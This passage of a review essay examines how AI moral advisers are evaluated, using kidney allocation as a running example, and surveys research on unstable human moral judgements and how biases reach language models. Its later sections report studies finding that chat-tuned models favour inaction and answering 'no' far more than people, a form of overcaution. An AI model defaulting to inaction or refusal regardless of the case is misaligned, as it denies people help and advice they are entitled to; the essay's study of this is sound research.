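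LaCroix and Luccioni would ask how well a system fits particular people's values instead of how ethical it is. Values clearly differ between people, so anyone reporting a score would have to state which values the test used and whose they were. They describe the relationship between a person and a system as delegation. The person gives the system a task, and problems arise if the system's objective differs from the person's or if one of them has information that the other lacks. For example, a hospital may want to give kidneys to the patients who would gain the most years of life, while its system has learned simply to favour younger patients.

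This would make scores more informative. "Agrees with this hospital's ethics committee in 93% of cases" is clearer than "93% ethical", and an auditor can see from it whom to question about the standard.

But it doesn't answer the surgeon's question of who should get the kidney. Advice that fits the committee's values helps her only if she has reason to think those values are good, and advice that fits her own values won't help much if she suspects she is mistaken. LaCroix and Luccioni recognise that somebody has to work out which values are appropriate, and criticise AI researchers for neglecting this. They add that even if utilitarianism were correct, people would have to ask whose utility to maximise. Most utilitarians already hold that everyone's utility counts equally.

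Refusing to choose a standard wouldn't free a system from human values either. Lu (2026) argues in *Meta-ethics and AI* that the ethics of current AI systems is an extension of their designers' ethics. A company that states no standard still builds one in, and users have no way of knowing what it is. That standard may often reflect commercial interests. In an analysis that LaCroix and Luccioni cite, 79% of the highly cited machine-learning papers had authors with ties to companies.

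### Reasonable disagreement

Snoswell and colleagues base their objection to ground truth on what Rawls called *reasonable pluralism*, the idea that reasonable people can disagree about moral questions even after careful thought. Their objection doesn't rely on doubts about moral facts. They make an exception for extreme cases.

Combining people's answers doesn't solve the problem, because different methods give different results and the combined views can contradict each other. Suppose three doctors consider a patient who drinks heavily:

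| | Will her drinking damage the kidney? | Should patients whose drinking will damage the kidney have lower priority? | Should she have lower priority on this ground? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor B | Yes | No | No |
| Doctor C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each doctor is consistent. Yet the majority accepts that the patient's drinking will damage the kidney and that such patients should have lower priority, but denies that she should have lower priority. A system that learned to match the majority on every question would give contradictory answers.

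Snoswell and colleagues would instead ask AI advisers to be reasonable, as people in a diverse society expect each other to be. A reasonable adviser reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats morally similar cases alike, and makes only reasonable mistakes. People who disagree with such an adviser can still predict how it will respond and cooperate with it. The reasons it gives must also be the real basis for its verdicts, and none of the papers the team surveyed had checked this.

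The proposal still gives human judgement a large role. It would divide moral reasoning into steps and compare a system with human experts at each one. It rejects a single answer key for hard cases, but testing would depend on people who reason well.

### Testing without a human baseline

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, try to remove the comparison with people altogether. They argue that a system can't follow any set of values unless its decisions form a coherent policy. Its decisions should stay the same when nothing morally relevant changes, and respond sensibly when something does. They score four conditions:

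- *Stability* (*S*) means that rewording a case doesn't change the decision. The score is 1 if every wording produces an action equally often, and 0 if the wordings split as evenly as possible between always and never producing it.
- *Monotonicity* (*M*) means that as one factor steadily increases, such as the amount of harm, the system doesn't switch back and forth. Apart from a correction for chance, the score is the net change in how often the system acts, divided by the total movement up and down.
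- *Decisiveness* (*D*) means that the system doesn't act in about half of identical runs and refrain in the other half. The score is the average of 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*) across levels of seriousness, where *p* is the share of runs in which it acts.
- *Pareto viability* (*P*) means that the system chooses an option when everyone affected prefers it and everyone in authority permits it. The score is 2*c* − 1, where *c* is the share of such cases in which it chooses correctly.

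Suppose a system intervenes in 20%, 40%, 60%, 50% and 80% of runs as the harm grows. The rate moves by 80 percentage points in total but ends only 60 points higher, so *M* is about 60/80, or 0.75. *D* is only 0.16 because most of the rates are close to a half. The overall score is (*S* × *M* × *D* × *P*)^¼, with a negative *P* counted as zero, so a zero on any one condition makes the overall score zero.

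The team tested nine language models on three simulated jobs. A monitoring system had to decide whether to stop a chemical leak without waiting for approval. A support agent had to decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who had already declined one. A financial firm's assistant had to decide whether to answer a question about data directly or only link to the privacy policy. Each job had five wordings and five levels of seriousness. The team ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times as an open dilemma, 20 times with everyone agreeing that the system should act, and 20 times with everyone agreeing that it shouldn't, for a total of 3,500 runs per model for each job.

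No model met all four conditions on every job. Average overall scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. For eight of the nine models, rewording a case changed how often the model acted by more than 50 percentage points at some level of seriousness. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the largest change was 99 points. Success on one job did not predict success on another. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the privacy question.

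Three scripted jobs are too few to rank the models, as Libert and colleagues acknowledge, and newer models may do better. The systems also had to act immediately, whereas decision support leaves the action to a person. But unstable advice would also be a problem for a surgeon, who would probably describe the case only once and so never find out that another description would have produced the opposite recommendation.

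### A consistent and vicious adviser

An adviser that always recommends giving the kidney to the richer patient, with one exception, would get a perfect overall score. Rewording the case doesn't change its advice, so its stability is 1. Its advice also stays the same as the poorer patient's condition worsens, but the monotonicity score allows a constant response, so that is 1 too. It never wavers, so its decisiveness is 1. The exception is when the richer patient no longer wants the kidney and everyone agrees that the poorer one should have it. The adviser then goes along with them, so its Pareto viability is also 1.

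Libert and colleagues could accept this result, because they offer the conditions only as a minimum that any acceptable system must meet. Their data contain a milder example. On the privacy question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the customer the details in almost every run, while Kimi K2.6 followed the firm's preference for restraint in 85–90% of runs. The two models had nearly opposite policies but scored 0.81 and 0.80. Both policies may be defensible, but the scores would have been just as close if one had been cruel.

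Rewarding consistency too strongly is also risky. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured openness so strongly that it sometimes chose to give the details even after being told that the firm's documents contained errors and that the customer would prefer to read the policy online. Libert and colleagues warn that training systems to raise the overall score might make them follow rules rigidly, so they recommend using the score only to check systems.

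Snoswell and colleagues' test can reject the adviser that favours the rich, because its verdicts fall outside the acceptable range and "this patient has more money" isn't an adequate reason. But consistency plays no part in that rejection, which depends on someone's judgement that wealth shouldn't decide who gets a kidney.

### Whether "reasonable" and "similar" need human judgement

Applying the word "reasonable" seems to require a moral judgement. Machidon and colleagues, for example, asked annotators to decide whether an excuse for not doing one's duty was reasonable. The annotators' answers became part of the standard, so the test still depended on human judgement even though the question was about reasonableness rather than rightness.

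"Morally similar" raises the same difficulty less obviously. Suppose two patients differ only in wealth, and the vicious adviser treats them differently. It will fail if the tester thinks wealth is irrelevant, but pass if the tester thinks wealth makes the cases morally different. Kierans and colleagues point out that there is no general method for working out which features of a situation are morally relevant. A moral theory can list them, but someone has to choose the theory.

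Libert and colleagues' conditions rely on such judgements too, although they describe Pareto viability as their only normative commitment. To measure monotonicity, someone has to decide that a series of cases differs in only one morally important respect. Decisiveness also depends on which options the system is given. If two patients have equal claims, some people would consider a coin toss the fairest method. A system that always recommended a coin toss would be decisive, but one that picked each patient in half of its runs would score zero, although the patients' chances would be the same under both systems.

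The best reply is that these tests require much less moral judgement than an answer key does. People who disagree about whether age and drinking should count can agree that a comma shouldn't decide who gets a kidney. Most would also agree that wealth shouldn't. A tester can use such judgements to reject bad advice without claiming to know which of the remaining recommendations is right. The tester can also state these judgements openly so that others can challenge them.

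This reply is convincing, but it narrows the view considerably. It supports the claim that no set of human verdicts should be the answer key for hard cases, but it means that testers still need human moral judgement. It also makes the limits of acceptable advice depend on judgements that could be widely shared and wrong. In a society where nearly everyone thought that the rich deserved better care, the vicious adviser would seem reasonable, and a critic would have to appeal to another moral judgement, such as that people's lives matter equally, to explain what was wrong with it.

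## How reliable human moral judgements are

Even the view that rejects an answer key relies on someone's moral judgement, so it matters how reliable such judgements are. Psychologists have tested this by describing the same case in different ways and by asking the same person about it again later. Their results are hard to interpret without a way to distinguish bias from a moral view the researcher doesn't share.

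### Two tests for bias

Researchers have two ways of deciding whether an influence on a judgement is a bias.

The *invariance test* checks a person's judgements against her own standards. A researcher changes a detail that she considers irrelevant and sees whether her verdict stays the same. Suppose a surgeon must choose whether a 70-year-old or a 30-year-old gets a transplant. She chooses the 70-year-old after reading that 80% of transplants like his succeed, but the 30-year-old after reading that 20% of transplants like the 70-year-old's fail. She would agree that the two figures describe the same risk, so the researcher can conclude that at least one of her verdicts is mistaken without knowing which.

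The *theory test* compares the verdict with what a moral theory implies. If utilitarianism favours the 30-year-old because he would gain more years of life, a researcher could count every vote for the 70-year-old as an error. But people who reject utilitarianism have no reason to agree that those votes are errors.

The invariance test requires a person to give the same verdict on two descriptions of a case whenever she accepts that they differ in nothing that matters. The theory test requires her verdict to match the answer given by a moral theory. A person who fails the invariance test has made a mistake somewhere, but one who passes may still be consistently wrong.

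The invariance test requires fewer moral assumptions, but people must still agree on which differences between cases are irrelevant. In Tobia et al.'s study, 19% of non-philosophers said that "you" would be obliged to shoot one person to save others, while 53% said that "Jim" would be. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, doubts that this difference is an error. Readers know more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's, so they may reasonably judge the two cases differently.

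Rewording a question can also change its meaning. *Wording effects in moral judgments* describes a survey in which people judged 15 short cases using one of four words. They were more likely to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". This may not be a bias, since an act can be wrong without anyone deserving blame for it. But researchers can't combine answers to the four questions as if they were answers to the same question.

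### The dispute over omission bias

*Omission bias* is a preference for inaction that the consequences don't justify. In "Reluctance to Vaccinate" (1990), Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but cause some deaths. Many participants would not vaccinate a child even if the vaccine would kill fewer children than the flu.

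These participants fail a theory test that counts only deaths. But many people think that causing a death is worse than allowing one, as Foot suggested when she introduced the trolley problem. If they are right, preferring inaction can be reasonable even when it leads to more deaths, and it is an error only where the difference between causing harm and allowing it doesn't matter.

The difference between causing harm and allowing it seems to matter less for vaccines than for the trolley problem. The same child faces the risk from the vaccine and the risk from the disease, and has every reason to want the smaller one. Diverting a trolley kills someone who was otherwise safe, so that person can object to being sacrificed for others. Critics of omission bias therefore have a stronger case about vaccines, but they need a moral argument in both cases.

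In the kidney case, there is only one kidney, so the patient the surgeon doesn't choose goes without a transplant. Suppose the hospital's software has already ranked the 30-year-old first. The surgeon thinks the 70-year-old has the stronger claim, but leaves the order alone because changing it feels like taking the kidney away from the 30-year-old. This looks like an error, because the 30-year-old never had the kidney. But if the hospital had already promised it to him, changing the order would break that promise, and the surgeon would have a reason to hesitate.

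In a study by Haidt and Baron that Demaree-Cotton reviews, people compared a harmful act with a harmful omission. 80% rated the act as worse when they read about the omission first, but only 50% did when they read about the act first. A second experiment found 66% and 39%. The order in which people read the two stories doesn't affect which is worse, so some of these answers must be mistaken. But the experiments don't show whether the mistake was to treat acts as worse than omissions or to treat them as equal.

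### Changes of wording and order

Schwitzgebel and Cushman adapted the disease question they put to philosophers from one by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In the original, 72% of people preferred the certain option to the gamble when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but only 22% did when they were described as deaths.

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, in which the wording stressed either good or bad outcomes. In each experiment, both wordings described the same expected outcome. The average difference between groups who read different wordings was half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.50). If opinion is otherwise evenly divided, an effect of this size would move support for an option from about 40% with one wording to about 60% with the other.

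This average is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish large effects than small ones. The team added 93 imputed results to stand in for the missing small effects, which lowered the average to 0.22. An effect of that size would move support from about 45% to about 55%. More than 80% of the results came from the disease problem and variations on it, so the estimate mostly reflects one kind of case. Before the correction, the effect was 0.55 in the original disease problem and 0.46 in other scenarios.

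Demaree-Cotton argues that effects like these leave most moral judgements unchanged. She was replying to Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who had argued that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to accept without supporting arguments. She agrees that a process which is wrong 45% of the time is too unreliable, but says the experiments don't show an error rate that high.

She estimated the share of affected judgements by subtracting one group's percentage from the other's. For example, Haidt and Baron asked whether lying about a used car is worse if the buyer is a friend. When the stranger version came first, 88% said it was, and when the friend version came first, 66% did. The difference is 22 percentage points, so she concludes that 78% of people would have given the same answer in either order. Across the studies in her review, the share whose answer would stay the same averaged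 about 80%.

McDonald and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, object that this calculation is invalid because the difference between two groups gives only the net change. Suppose 60 people in 100 would choose the 70-year-old under one description of the hospital's case, and 40 in 100 under another. It could be that 20 people would switch away from him and nobody would switch towards him, or that all 60 would switch away and the other 40 would switch towards him. Anywhere from 20% to 100% of people could therefore be changing their verdict, so Demaree-Cotton's 80% is the most that could be unaffected.

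To find out how many people change their moral judgement when a question is worded differently, researchers have to give both versions to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing effect and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements. However, participants may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, so this design could miss effects that wording has when people see only one version, as they usually do outside an experiment.

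Several influences can also act on the same judgement. If wording, order and a third influence each had an independent 20% chance of determining a verdict, only about 51% of verdicts would not be determined by any of them. Demaree-Cotton replies to this objection that nobody has measured how such effects combine. They might overlap, with the same uncertain people responding to all of them.

She argues more persuasively that weakly held judgements are the most vulnerable. The order of the cases affects verdicts about diverting the trolley, but several studies found no effect on verdicts about pushing a man into its path. Research outside ethics also suggests that framing has less influence on strongly held attitudes. Most experiments use strange dilemmas about which people have no settled view, so everyday moral judgements may be more reliable than the 80% figure suggests. But people are most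 likely to want advice about hard cases, and this argument doesn't show that their judgements about those are reliable.

A framing effect is also more likely to change the majority answer when opinion is close. Changing the order of the used-car stories moved many answers but left a majority on the same side. In Haidt and Baron's second comparison of acts and omissions, changing the order reversed the majority, from 66% to 39%. A benchmark that records only the majority's answer would have changed in the second case but not in the first.

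Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing may change how strongly people hold a judgement even if they don't switch sides. Counting only changed verdicts can miss this effect, which matters for any standard that uses ratings. If a new description lowers support for a patient's claim to a kidney from 9 to 6 out of 10, he could lose it to someone rated 7, although nobody has decided that his claim is bad.

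How people are asked can also reverse their moral rankings. Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) report six studies with 719 participants in *Moral preference reversals*. People who rated acts separately thought it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one indirectly to save a few. The ranking reversed when people saw the two acts together, perhaps because the numbers saved are hard to evaluate alone but easy to compare. Landy and colleagues conclude that people sometimes construct moral judgements in the moment, which supports what Liu and colleagues said about artificial moral advisors.

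### The same person on another day

People also change their answers when the question stays the same. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in each of six dilemmas. Participants answered on a seven-point scale, then answered again about a week later. On average, 14% moved from one side of the scale to the other, and the typical move covered about half the scale. More than half the participants switched sides on at least one dilemma.

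These changes would be welcome if people had thought about the cases and found better reasons, so the researchers asked the participants a third time. People who had switched sides between the first two sessions were more likely than others to switch again, which suggests that they had not settled on a better answer. Only about a fifth of the reversals came from participants who said that reflection or discussion had changed their mind.

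Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, also tested whether people's moral judgements are stable, using choices between kidney patients. In their larger study, participants chose between pairs of patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, and six of these came up twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. The researchers analysed the answers of the 52 people who completed at least half of the task.

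Three of the repeated pairs were easy, and participants gave their usual answer to them more than 99% of the time on average. The other three were controversial:

| Patient A | Patient B | Choices of A | Average share of usual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 25 years, 2 elderly dependents, waited 5 years, can work 10 hours a week, normal weight | Gains 20 years, 1 elderly dependent, waited 7 years, can work 30 hours a week, overweight | 63.2% | 85.8% |
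| Gains 10 years, 1 elderly dependent, waited 5 years, can work 20 hours a week, underweight | Gains 20 years, no elderly dependents, waited 3 years, can work 40 hours a week, obese | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Gains 5 years, no elderly dependents, waited 7 years, can work 20 hours a week, normal weight | Gains 10 years, 2 elderly dependents, waited 3 years, can work 30 hours a week, obese | 71.9% | 87.9% |

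If a person who gives her usual answer 86% of the time were asked the same question in two surveys, her answers would differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Participants also varied widely around the averages. Some never changed their answer to a controversial pair, while others chose each patient about equally often.

Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, and found that people changed their answers more often when those weights gave the two patients similar scores. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of these changes. Participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for the second pair in the table. They also had to confirm each choice, and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

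Some people who change their answers to the same case may be indifferent between the options. Someone who thinks two patients have equal claims can choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without changing her mind. The decision still matters to the patients, though, and a system trained on Monday's answer would treat an arbitrary choice as a moral preference.

The researchers also trained a separate model on each session's answers. Models of the same person in different sessions agreed on 79.6% of pairs, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of different people. Part of the disagreement comes from the modelling, because models of simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule agreed only 88.6% of the time.

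*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with more people, found much the same. The 404 people it analysed, who had each completed at least three sessions, changed their answers to repeated pairs 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. Models were worse at predicting the answers of the people who changed most, and their errors with these people increased over time.

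Some participants seemed to simplify their method by considering fewer features in later sessions, while others varied without a clear pattern. A designer might want to follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness. Keswani and colleagues point out that a designer can't tell from choices alone which kind of change has happened. A participant might drop a feature, for instance, because she has decided it is irrelevant or because she wants to finish sooner.

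Asking people to explain their judgements may help. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the public about how doctors should allocate kidneys. The researchers wanted to know whether AI can model the important parts of people's moral reasoning, since a system that leaves these out may be inaccurate and lose people's trust. But explanations are imperfect evidence too, because people don't always know what has influenced them.

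Instability of this kind is mostly random, so it does less harm to a survey of the public than to a model of one surgeon. Suppose 80 people in 100 usually favour the same patient, and everyone gives their usual answer 86% of the time. A single survey would then record about 72 votes for that patient. The majority still favours the same patient, but a soft label of 0.72 would make the public look more divided than it is, because it counts individual wavering as disagreement between people. Framing is a more serious problem, because every participant reads the same wording, so adding participants won't cancel its effect.

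### Discounting judgements because of their origin

Some philosophers would reject certain moral judgements because of where they come from, even if people make them consistently. Singer argued for this in "Ethics and Intuitions" (2005), using brain scans by the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues. Areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered cases like pushing a man in front of a trolley than when they considered cases like diverting it with a switch. Singer suggested that humans evolved a strong reaction against violence at close range, because for most of their history that was the only way to kill anyone, but never evolved a similar reaction to switches. He concluded that the reaction against pushing is a product of this history and deserves no weight.

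The philosopher Selim Berker replied in "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" (2009). He thought that the best version of the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The reaction against pushing responds to how close and personal the harm is.
2. How close and personal a harm is makes no moral difference.
3. The reaction therefore responds to something morally irrelevant, so it deserves no weight.

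Science can support only the first premise. The second is a moral claim, which brain scans cannot establish. Someone who thinks personal violence really is worse can accept all the scan results and still reject the conclusion. Berker also pointed out that evolution presumably shaped the wish to save more lives too. If an evolutionary origin discredits one judgement, it seems to discredit both.

In "Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality" (2014), Greene accepts that the argument needs a moral premise, but thinks almost everyone could share it. In an earlier experiment by his team, about 31% of people approved of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, while about 63% approved of using a distant switch to drop him through a trapdoor. The man's body stops the trolley either way, so the usual objection to using a person as a means applies to both. Few people would say that killing is worse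 because it takes physical force, and most probably don't realise that this affects their judgement. The experiment contributes to the argument by showing people that their verdicts depend on a factor they would reject.

This reply works, but it turns the argument into an invariance test, which checks whether a verdict changes with something people consider irrelevant. This verdict does, and that would count against it just as strongly if nobody knew how the reaction had evolved. The evidence also discredits only part of the reaction, since more than a third of people still objected to the trapdoor.

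Suppose an experiment found that people favour good-looking kidney patients. Nearly everyone would agree to discount that preference, whatever its cause. Now suppose people favour younger patients because humans evolved to protect the young. This would explain why many people choose the 30-year-old, but they would be wrong to do so only if age shouldn't count, and whether age should count is the question the hospital was asking.

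Greene also compares moral thinking to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. He argues that gut reactions, the automatic settings, work well in situations that evolution, culture or experience has prepared people for. For unfamiliar problems, he recommends slower reasoning, the manual mode. Allocating kidneys is a new problem for humans, so by his argument a survey participant's first reaction deserves little weight. A transplant surgeon has more experience, but experience improves judgement mainly when people learn whether they were right, and a surgeon rarely learns whether her decision was right.

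Slower reasoning doesn't guarantee reliable judgements either. The philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study were just as susceptible to wording when they had to stop and think, and the participants in Boerstler and colleagues' study were slower when they gave unusual answers.

### Whether less bias makes a better adviser

*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) argues that even if human judgements contain biases, an adviser with fewer of them would not necessarily be better. The paper distinguishes social stereotypes, which most researchers want to remove from language models, from cognitive biases such as framing effects. It objects to two assumptions behind attempts to remove cognitive biases.

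Dentella and colleagues dispute the first assumption, that cognitive biases only do harm. They argue that mental shortcuts often lead to good decisions, and that whether one is useful depends on the situation. For example, a doctor may describe a treatment by its survival rate to give a frightened patient hope. That may be kind, but it doesn't show that her choice should depend on the description. A second doctor who mentioned the death rate could lead her to the opposite decision.

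The second assumption is that removing a bias makes a system neutral. The example is a self-driving car that will hit three pedestrians unless it turns and hits one. A car with a bias towards inaction stays on course, and an engineer who removes the bias has to decide what the car should do instead. If the engineer programs it to minimise deaths, the car follows a different moral view. The argument against this assumption is convincing for omission bias, because people reasonably disagree about whether the preference for inaction is an error.

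The argument is weaker for framing effects. A researcher doesn't need to take a side on age or drinking to say that a recommendation shouldn't change when "80% survive" is reworded as "20% die". But to correct the problem, someone must decide which answer the system should give to both descriptions. A designer could avoid that choice by having the system report that its recommendation depends on the wording and leave the decision to the surgeon.

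Dentella and colleagues offer a choice between removing all cognitive biases and keeping those that work well in practice. They acknowledge that the second option requires a view about what counts as working well. Their paper, a short comment without new experiments, shows that a low bias score is poor evidence of good advice unless the tester explains why each item on the list counts as a bias. It doesn't show that a biased adviser does better.

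### Which judgements are fit to use

The evidence best supports verdicts on cases where nearly all the relevant features favour one side. In Boerstler and colleagues' studies, people agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, on roughly 99% of such judgements. Keswani and colleagues found less stability. Even for the most stable pairs of options, people gave the usual answer only about 94% of the time. A designer can still reasonably treat the majority's verdict on such cases as a minimum standard for AI advice, after checking that it doesn't rest on a shared prejudice, which would produce equally stable answers.

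For closer cases, one answer from each person isn't enough. If someone gives her usual answer 86% of the time and her answers are independent, the majority of three answers will match it about 95% of the time, and the majority of five about 98%. Someone who chooses each patient equally often has no usual answer. A survey should record a tie for her, and it would need fewer repetitions if it let people report ties themselves.

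Repeating a question in the same words would only repeat any framing effect, so researchers should also vary the wording and the order. A majority that holds under every version is much better evidence than a larger majority under only one. The task should also resemble the real decision. If a hospital has to choose between patients, for example, people should compare the patients directly rather than rate them one at a time. For a decision about a single patient, such as whether to withdraw treatment, judging the case on its own may be more suitable.

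Some evidence supports asking people what matters in a case as well as what to do. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* discusses a study in which framing did not affect people's judgements about which features of a case were morally relevant. If that result holds more widely, it supports using the public's judgements to decide whether age or drinking should count at all. But these judgements don't settle how much each feature should count, which is usually the difficult part.

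Asking people about general principles instead of particular cases may not produce more stable answers. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) compared people's verdicts on dilemmas to their agreement with general moral statements and found the two about equally stable. A researcher who asks about principles would therefore still have to ask more than once.

Careful questioning takes a lot of time, and it changes who takes part. Of the 1,410 people who joined Keswani and colleagues' study, only 132 completed all five sessions and passed the attention checks. Those who finish may be more patient or more interested in the subject than the public they are supposed to represent. A hospital could lose fewer participants by repeating only the close cases, because people change their answers to clear cases much less often.

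## Whether human biases carry over into AI recommendations

Language models learn from people's writing and ratings, so they could repeat human errors or exaggerate them. They could also avoid human errors but make different ones. A surgeon whose judgements change with the wording of a case, and who hopes for steadier advice from an AI system, may therefore not get it.

### Four routes from people to advice

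A bias could reach a model through its training text. If people often write about heavy drinkers with contempt, a model that learns to predict their writing may recommend against giving drinkers a kidney. If so, the bias should be present after pretraining, before any fine-tuning. Training two models on texts that differ only in how they describe drinkers would give better evidence, but this is expensive.

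Biases can carry over more directly through labels. A designer who fine-tunes a model on the public's verdicts about kidney patients is training it to reproduce any prejudice behind those verdicts. To test for this, a researcher could fine-tune one copy of a model on prejudiced labels and another on corrected labels, then compare their advice.

Ratings could teach the model a bias that the raters' own decisions don't show, because raters judge the model's answers and not the case itself. For example, a rater might personally choose the 70-year-old but still prefer advice to leave the hospital's existing ranking alone, because that advice sounds careful. Showing that this happens would require the ratings themselves and a comparison of the model before and after training on them.

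Human biases can also carry over when developers choose which version of a model to release. Developers often train several versions and release the one that scores best on a benchmark. If the benchmark contains a human bias, they may pick a version that shares it, even if they never trained any version on the benchmark. A researcher would need access to the rejected versions to check whether this happened.

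### Inherited, amplified and new biases

To compare a model with people, researchers have to give both the same cases and measure the bias the same way. If the bias is about the same size in both, the model may have inherited it. If it points in the same direction but is larger in the model, it is amplified. If people show little or none of it, it is new. But size alone doesn't reveal the cause, since a model and people could share a bias for unrelated reasons.

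Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, found that people and GPT-4 showed a similar bias, assigning more blame for a crash when an automated system caused it than when a human driver did. In an earlier experiment, 325 Chinese participants had read about a fatal crash in a partly automated car, caused by the driver in one version and by the automated system in the other. On a scale from 1 to 10, their average blame rating was 7.42 for the driver and 7.92 for the automated system and its manufacturer. Chu and colleagues put the same questions to ChatGPT in 2023, in about 90 separate chats for each version. GPT-4 gave the driver 8.30 and the system and manufacturer 9.01. GPT-3.5 showed no reliable difference.

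The gap on the ten-point scale was 0.50 for people and 0.71 for GPT-4. Measured in standard deviations, the effect was 0.27 for people and 0.99 for GPT-4, a larger difference mostly because GPT-4's ratings varied much less from chat to chat than people's ratings varied from person to person. For someone who asks for advice once, the gap in points is more useful.

The comparison was also uneven, because one group of participants was blaming a single driver and the other was blaming a machine and a company together. A second study avoided this by asking only about the driver, human or machine, in crashes caused by bad luck such as a falling tree. GPT-4 again judged the machine's actions more harmful and more wrong than the human's. In a third study, which used a newly written crash story, people and both models judged the machine more harshly. The models are unlikely to have seen that story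 in training, so they were probably not repeating memorised answers.

Chu and colleagues leave open whether the harsher judgement is a mistake, since people may reasonably hold a new technology to a higher standard. They also suggest that the causes may differ between people and GPT-4. The Chinese participants reported stronger negative feelings about the machine's crash, which might explain their ratings, whereas GPT-4 may only have learned how people write about such crashes. The study tested finished chatbots, so it can't show whether the bias came from the training text or from fine-tuning.

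### Doing nothing and saying "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) is the most thorough comparison of people's and models' moral biases. It covers GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, all released in 2023 or 2024.

Their first study gave 22 dilemmas to the models and to 285 people from a representative US sample. Nine of the dilemmas set a person's own interests against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. On these, the models were more altruistic than people. The other 13 set costs and benefits against a moral rule, in decisions such as those about assisted suicide and whistleblowing. On these, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the models favoured inaction whether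 or not acting meant breaking the rule, so respect for moral rules doesn't explain the preference.

A model that answers "no" to "Should she report her colleague?" may favour inaction, or it may just tend to answer "no". Asking "Should she keep quiet?" separates the two, because a model that favours inaction will answer "yes", while one that tends to answer "no" will do so again and reverse its advice. The second study, with 474 new participants, used dilemmas reworded in this way. The preference for inaction appeared again, and most of the models also leaned towards "no", while people's answers stayed fairly stable.

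The third study, with 491 participants, used everyday problems adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models again showed both biases. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the difference between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models.

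404 Media also reports figures on the preference for inaction, based on questions about helping others. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before. If the models were simply more altruistic than people, they would have chosen it more often in both situations. The gap of nearly 50 points therefore measures how much they favoured doing nothing.

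In the first study, people also preferred inaction, but less strongly than the AI models did, so the models' preference fits the definition of an amplified bias. People didn't show this preference in the everyday cases, so there it looks more like a new bias. The models' lean towards "no" seems to be new in both kinds of case.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar bias outside moral dilemmas. People tend to agree with whatever a survey question proposes. The earlier-generation models tested in the paper tended to answer "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, replacing the neutral answers A and B with "yes" and "no" increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. If the models had merely copied how people answer surveys, they should have tended to agree instead.

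### Why the evidence points to fine-tuning

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the two biases. One was only pretrained, one was fine-tuned by its developer as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, had extra training on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong preferences for inaction and for answering "no".

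The pretrained version did not show the biases, which suggests they did not come straight from human writing. Centaur, which was further trained on records of how people behave in experiments, did not show them either, so not all further training produces them, even when a model learns from people's choices. The remaining explanation is something specific to the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

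The study doesn't show which part of that training is responsible. Chatbot training usually combines example answers, people's ratings and rules about avoiding harm, and any of these might favour cautious advice. The comparison covers only one family of models. Pretrained models can also be bad at following instructions, and a model that answered at random would appear unbiased because it would choose action and inaction equally often.

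Ratings could produce a strong bias from a weak preference, as an idealised calculation shows. Suppose a model is equally likely to recommend action or inaction, and raters prefer the answer that recommends inaction in 55% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually penalises the model for moving too far from where it started. If *β* is the strength of that penalty, the best the training can do is to reach

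new odds = old odds × (55/45)^(1/*β*).

With *β* at 0.1, the odds that the model recommends inaction rise from 1 to about 7.4, so it does so 88% of the time, or 98% with *β* at 0.05. Raters who are almost evenly divided could therefore produce a model that nearly always recommends inaction. Nobody has shown that this happened to Llama 3.1. Showing it would require checking whether its raters preferred answers that recommended inaction.

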